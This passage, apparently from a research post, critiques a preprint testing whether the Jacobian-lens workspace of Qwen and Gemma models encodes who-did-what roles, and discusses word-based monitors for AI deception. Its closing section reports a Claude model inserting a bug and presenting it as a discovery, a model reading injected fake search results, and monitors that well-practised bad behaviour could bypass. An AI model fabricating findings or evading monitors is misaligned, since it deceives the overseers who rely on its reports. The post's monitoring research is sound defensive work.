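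More flexible probes did no better on the J-space. The quadratic probe, included to detect tensor products, scored 0.522 at the person's word in Qwen and 0.449 in Gemma-3-12B. Another nonlinear probe did about as well, and both did better on the random subspace. Changing the penalty on large probe weights raised the J-space score to 0.645 at best, while the random subspace reached 0.678 to 0.724.

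The quadratic probe is only a partial check because it used 2,048 randomly chosen products out of the about 13 million that a state of 5,120 numbers has. This matters because the lens did show some grammar, with "Passive" among the top words in Gemma-3-27B-IT and "verb" among those in Qwen. A sentence's voice and the order of the people in it together determine who did what, but neither does so alone. If the J-space held both, a linear probe could miss the role, and so could a quadratic probe that included few of the relevant products.

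### Pushing the model towards a role

Dawlah and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They looked for a direction *r* associated with a person's role, then added it to the hidden state or subtracted it:

*h* → *h* ± *cr*

where *c* sets the strength. If pushing the doctor's state towards "agent" makes the model answer "the doctor" more often, that could mean the model now has the doctor as the agent. It could also mean that the model has simply become more inclined to say "doctor".

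Their binding score is meant to separate these. The appendix works through a set of four sentences, each followed by "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The". The log-odds compare the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer" as the next word and are positive if "doctor" is more likely.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 8.75 |
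| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The average is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The binding score is

original gap − average of the gaps after the two pushes

The appendix doesn't give the log-odds after a push, so the outcomes here are invented. If a push towards "agent" raised all four numbers by 1 and a push towards "patient" lowered them all by 1, the pushes would only change how likely the model is to say "doctor". The gap would stay at 10.25 both times, so the score would be 0.

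Now suppose the pushes change the role. A push towards "agent" should mostly affect sentences where the doctor is the patient. Say it raises those sentences by 2 and the others by 0.5, which narrows the gap to 8.75. A push towards "patient" lowers the agent sentences by 2 and the others by 0.5, so the gap is again 8.75 and the score is 1.5.

The pushes changed the answers in the two Gemma models. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way raised the log-odds by 0.94, pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, and a random direction had almost no effect. But the binding scores did not indicate a changed role. At the strongest push in Gemma-3-27B-IT, which moved the log-odds by 1.26 on average, the binding score was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef or a farmer. In Gemma-3-12B the two scores were −0.014 and −0.031, and in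 Qwen both were close to zero.

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the workspace has directions that steer what a model reports about roles, but not the representation it uses to assign them. The steering experiment is weak support for this, mainly because of how they chose *r*. They averaged the gradient

∂(*z*_person − *z*_other) / ∂*h*

over sentences with both roles, where *z* is the score of each possible answer. This finds the direction that most increases the model's tendency to name that person. One would expect it to change the answer regardless of role, which is what happened. The formula doesn't restrict the direction to the J-space either.

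They also subtracted the average state for patients from the average state for agents, which is closer to a role direction. At the end of the sentence, this difference varied too much between samples to meet their threshold, and steering the model along it didn't shift its answers.

A check on the editing method also failed. Swapping the lens coordinates for "doctor" and "nurse" should have made the model more likely to name the other person, but it moved the probability by less than 0.005 in all three models, below the minimum of 0.05 that Dawlah and colleagues had set. Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps work by applying them at every position and across many layers. Dawlah and colleagues edited one layer, and they acknowledge that their edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

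The changes may also have been made too late in the network. In the belief stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had retrieved its answer by about 70% of the way through its layers. If these models look up roles at a similar depth, changing the doctor's state at 75% would not affect the lookup.

### Removing the workspace

The last experiment removes the ten most active lens directions from the hidden state at one position and asks two kinds of question. One is about roles, and the other is about which of the two people fits a professional description. The second is a control for general damage, since it requires knowing who is in the sentence but not who did what. The binding-specific deficit is

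(share of the role margin lost) − (share of the control margin lost)

where the margin is how strongly the model favours the right answer, in log-odds. A deficit of 0.275 means that the loss on roles was 27.5 percentage points larger than the loss on the control.

| Model | Position | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit, J-space removed | Deficit, random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
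| Qwen3.6-27B | Person | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | End of sentence | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Person | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | End of sentence | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Person | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | End of sentence | 0.990 | 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the J-space at the person's word clearly damages binding. Accuracy on the control question stayed at 0.920, and removing a random subspace had almost no effect. These results contradict the general claim that the workspace plays no part in role binding in language models.

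The paper reports no binding-specific damage in the other two models. This finding is convincing for Qwen, where removing the J-space changed the hidden state about five times as much as removing the random subspace did, and still had almost no effect on roles. It is less convincing for Gemma-3-12B, whose deficit at the person's word is nearly the same as in the larger Gemma. Dawlah and colleagues discount this deficit because accuracy on the control question fell too, and because the two kinds of question already differed in difficulty for the model before the removal. Those are good reasons not to count the deficit as evidence of binding-specific damage, but they don't show that there was no such damage.

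The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT could occur even if the J-space doesn't store the role. Later attention heads might use the J-space part of the representation of "doctor" to find the right position, then read the role from the rest of the representation. Removing the J-space would then break the lookup but leave the role intact. The near-chance probe accuracies in the first table don't settle this, because they were measured at the end of the sentence and the damage occurs at the person's word.

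It is also unclear why this model differs. It is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions. Qwen is about the same size and shows no effect, so size alone may not be the reason, but Qwen comes from a different model family. Running the test on the base version of Gemma-3-27B would help separate the effect of instruction training from that of size.

### The R-lens

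Dawlah and colleagues repeated the ablation in Gemma-3-27B-IT with a second kind of lens, the R-lens, which they describe in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, they call it a version of the Jacobian lens that calculates derivatives more accurately. In their review of earlier work, they say it labels directions by relation, whereas the Jacobian lens labels them by word. If the second description were right, the R-lens would be an obvious tool for finding bindings.

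The original post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026), supports only the first. The R-lens is still a vocabulary lens, but it changes the backward pass, which calculates how a small change in an early layer affects the last one. Errors can build up over many layers, so the R-lens treats some quantities as constants, such as the number that normalisation divides by. It also splits the effect evenly between two signals that the network multiplies together. It does not change the calculation for attention.

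These changes help most in early layers. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens detected "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens detected it only at layer 14. The tests covered unspoken intermediate words, misspellings and planned rhymes, but not roles.

The R-lens and the Jacobian lens released with it gave binding-specific deficits of 0.280 and 0.299, close to the 0.275 from the lens in the main experiment, so the result is less likely to depend on how one lens was fitted. But the two released together share a forward pass and 25 fitting prompts, according to the release notes, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. Their agreement is therefore not evidence from a tool that looks for relations.

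### How far the result extends

This recent preprint uses simple sentences about pairs of people with familiar jobs. Grammatical roles are a few categories that recur in almost every sentence, so a model could have a lasting representation of "agent", whereas the link between Alice and France exists only in one text. If the J-space lacks even the recurring categories, it may well lack temporary links too, but nobody has tested that.

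The J-space component in these experiments is also an approximation. It contains the directions of at most 16 words, found by a slightly different method from Gurnee and colleagues'. A monitor with the lens scores for every word in the vocabulary would have far more information, as in the toy example with the slot coordinate, but not in a form a person could read.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lends some support to the earlier argument that averaging may hide pointers. It shows that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts, and the effects of a general tag for "agent" would probably vary between contexts.

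The lens seems to work in at least one of the three models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's request, reports reproducing several of the original findings on Qwen3.6-27B. It doesn't work in every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, though these models are much smaller and older.

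### Consequences for word-based monitoring

Two of Gurnee and colleagues' examples of the lens show why roles matter. In one, someone had given Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" while the model read them. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, decided to insert one and present it as a discovery, and the lens again listed "fake". A person can tell from the transcript that the model had noticed a deception in the first case and was carrying one out in the second, but can't tell this from the word "fake".

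So a monitor that raises an alarm at every "fake" or "deceive" could catch both cases. But it would also raise false alarms, particularly if users try to deceive the model much more often than the model tries to deceive them. If its operators raised the threshold to reduce those alarms, the monitor would start to miss real cases, because the operators can't tell from the words which alarms are false.

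Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for a similar purpose, as a low-effort way to flag transcripts for review. They don't claim that watching the J-space is enough. A well-practised bad behavior might bypass it, and some plans can't be named in a single word. Nanda similarly considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them.

Word lists give mixed results even for a single concept, with no roles to bind. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used them to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A readout based on Anthropic's had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, while a longer word list had 0.717, so the choice of words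 matters a good deal. On one set, however, the longer list reached only 0.516.

In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader reports testing the lens on a model that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

Researchers also use word counts to judge what a model believes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how often words related to falsity appear in the Jacobian lens while a model writes about a claim. This is reasonable for one claim at a time. If a text contained both a true claim and a false one, an average over the whole text wouldn't show which one the model doubted.

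To recover who is deceiving whom, a monitor could add a trained readout, such as propositional probes or a simple probe for roles. The poor transfer to new pairs of people may matter less here, because the two parties are always the model and the user. Training a probe on that one pair would be closer to the within-pair tests, where accuracy was 0.975 or higher. Finding training examples would be harder, because Dawlah and colleagues used sentences that state who did what, while a monitor has to detect a plan that the model may never put into words.
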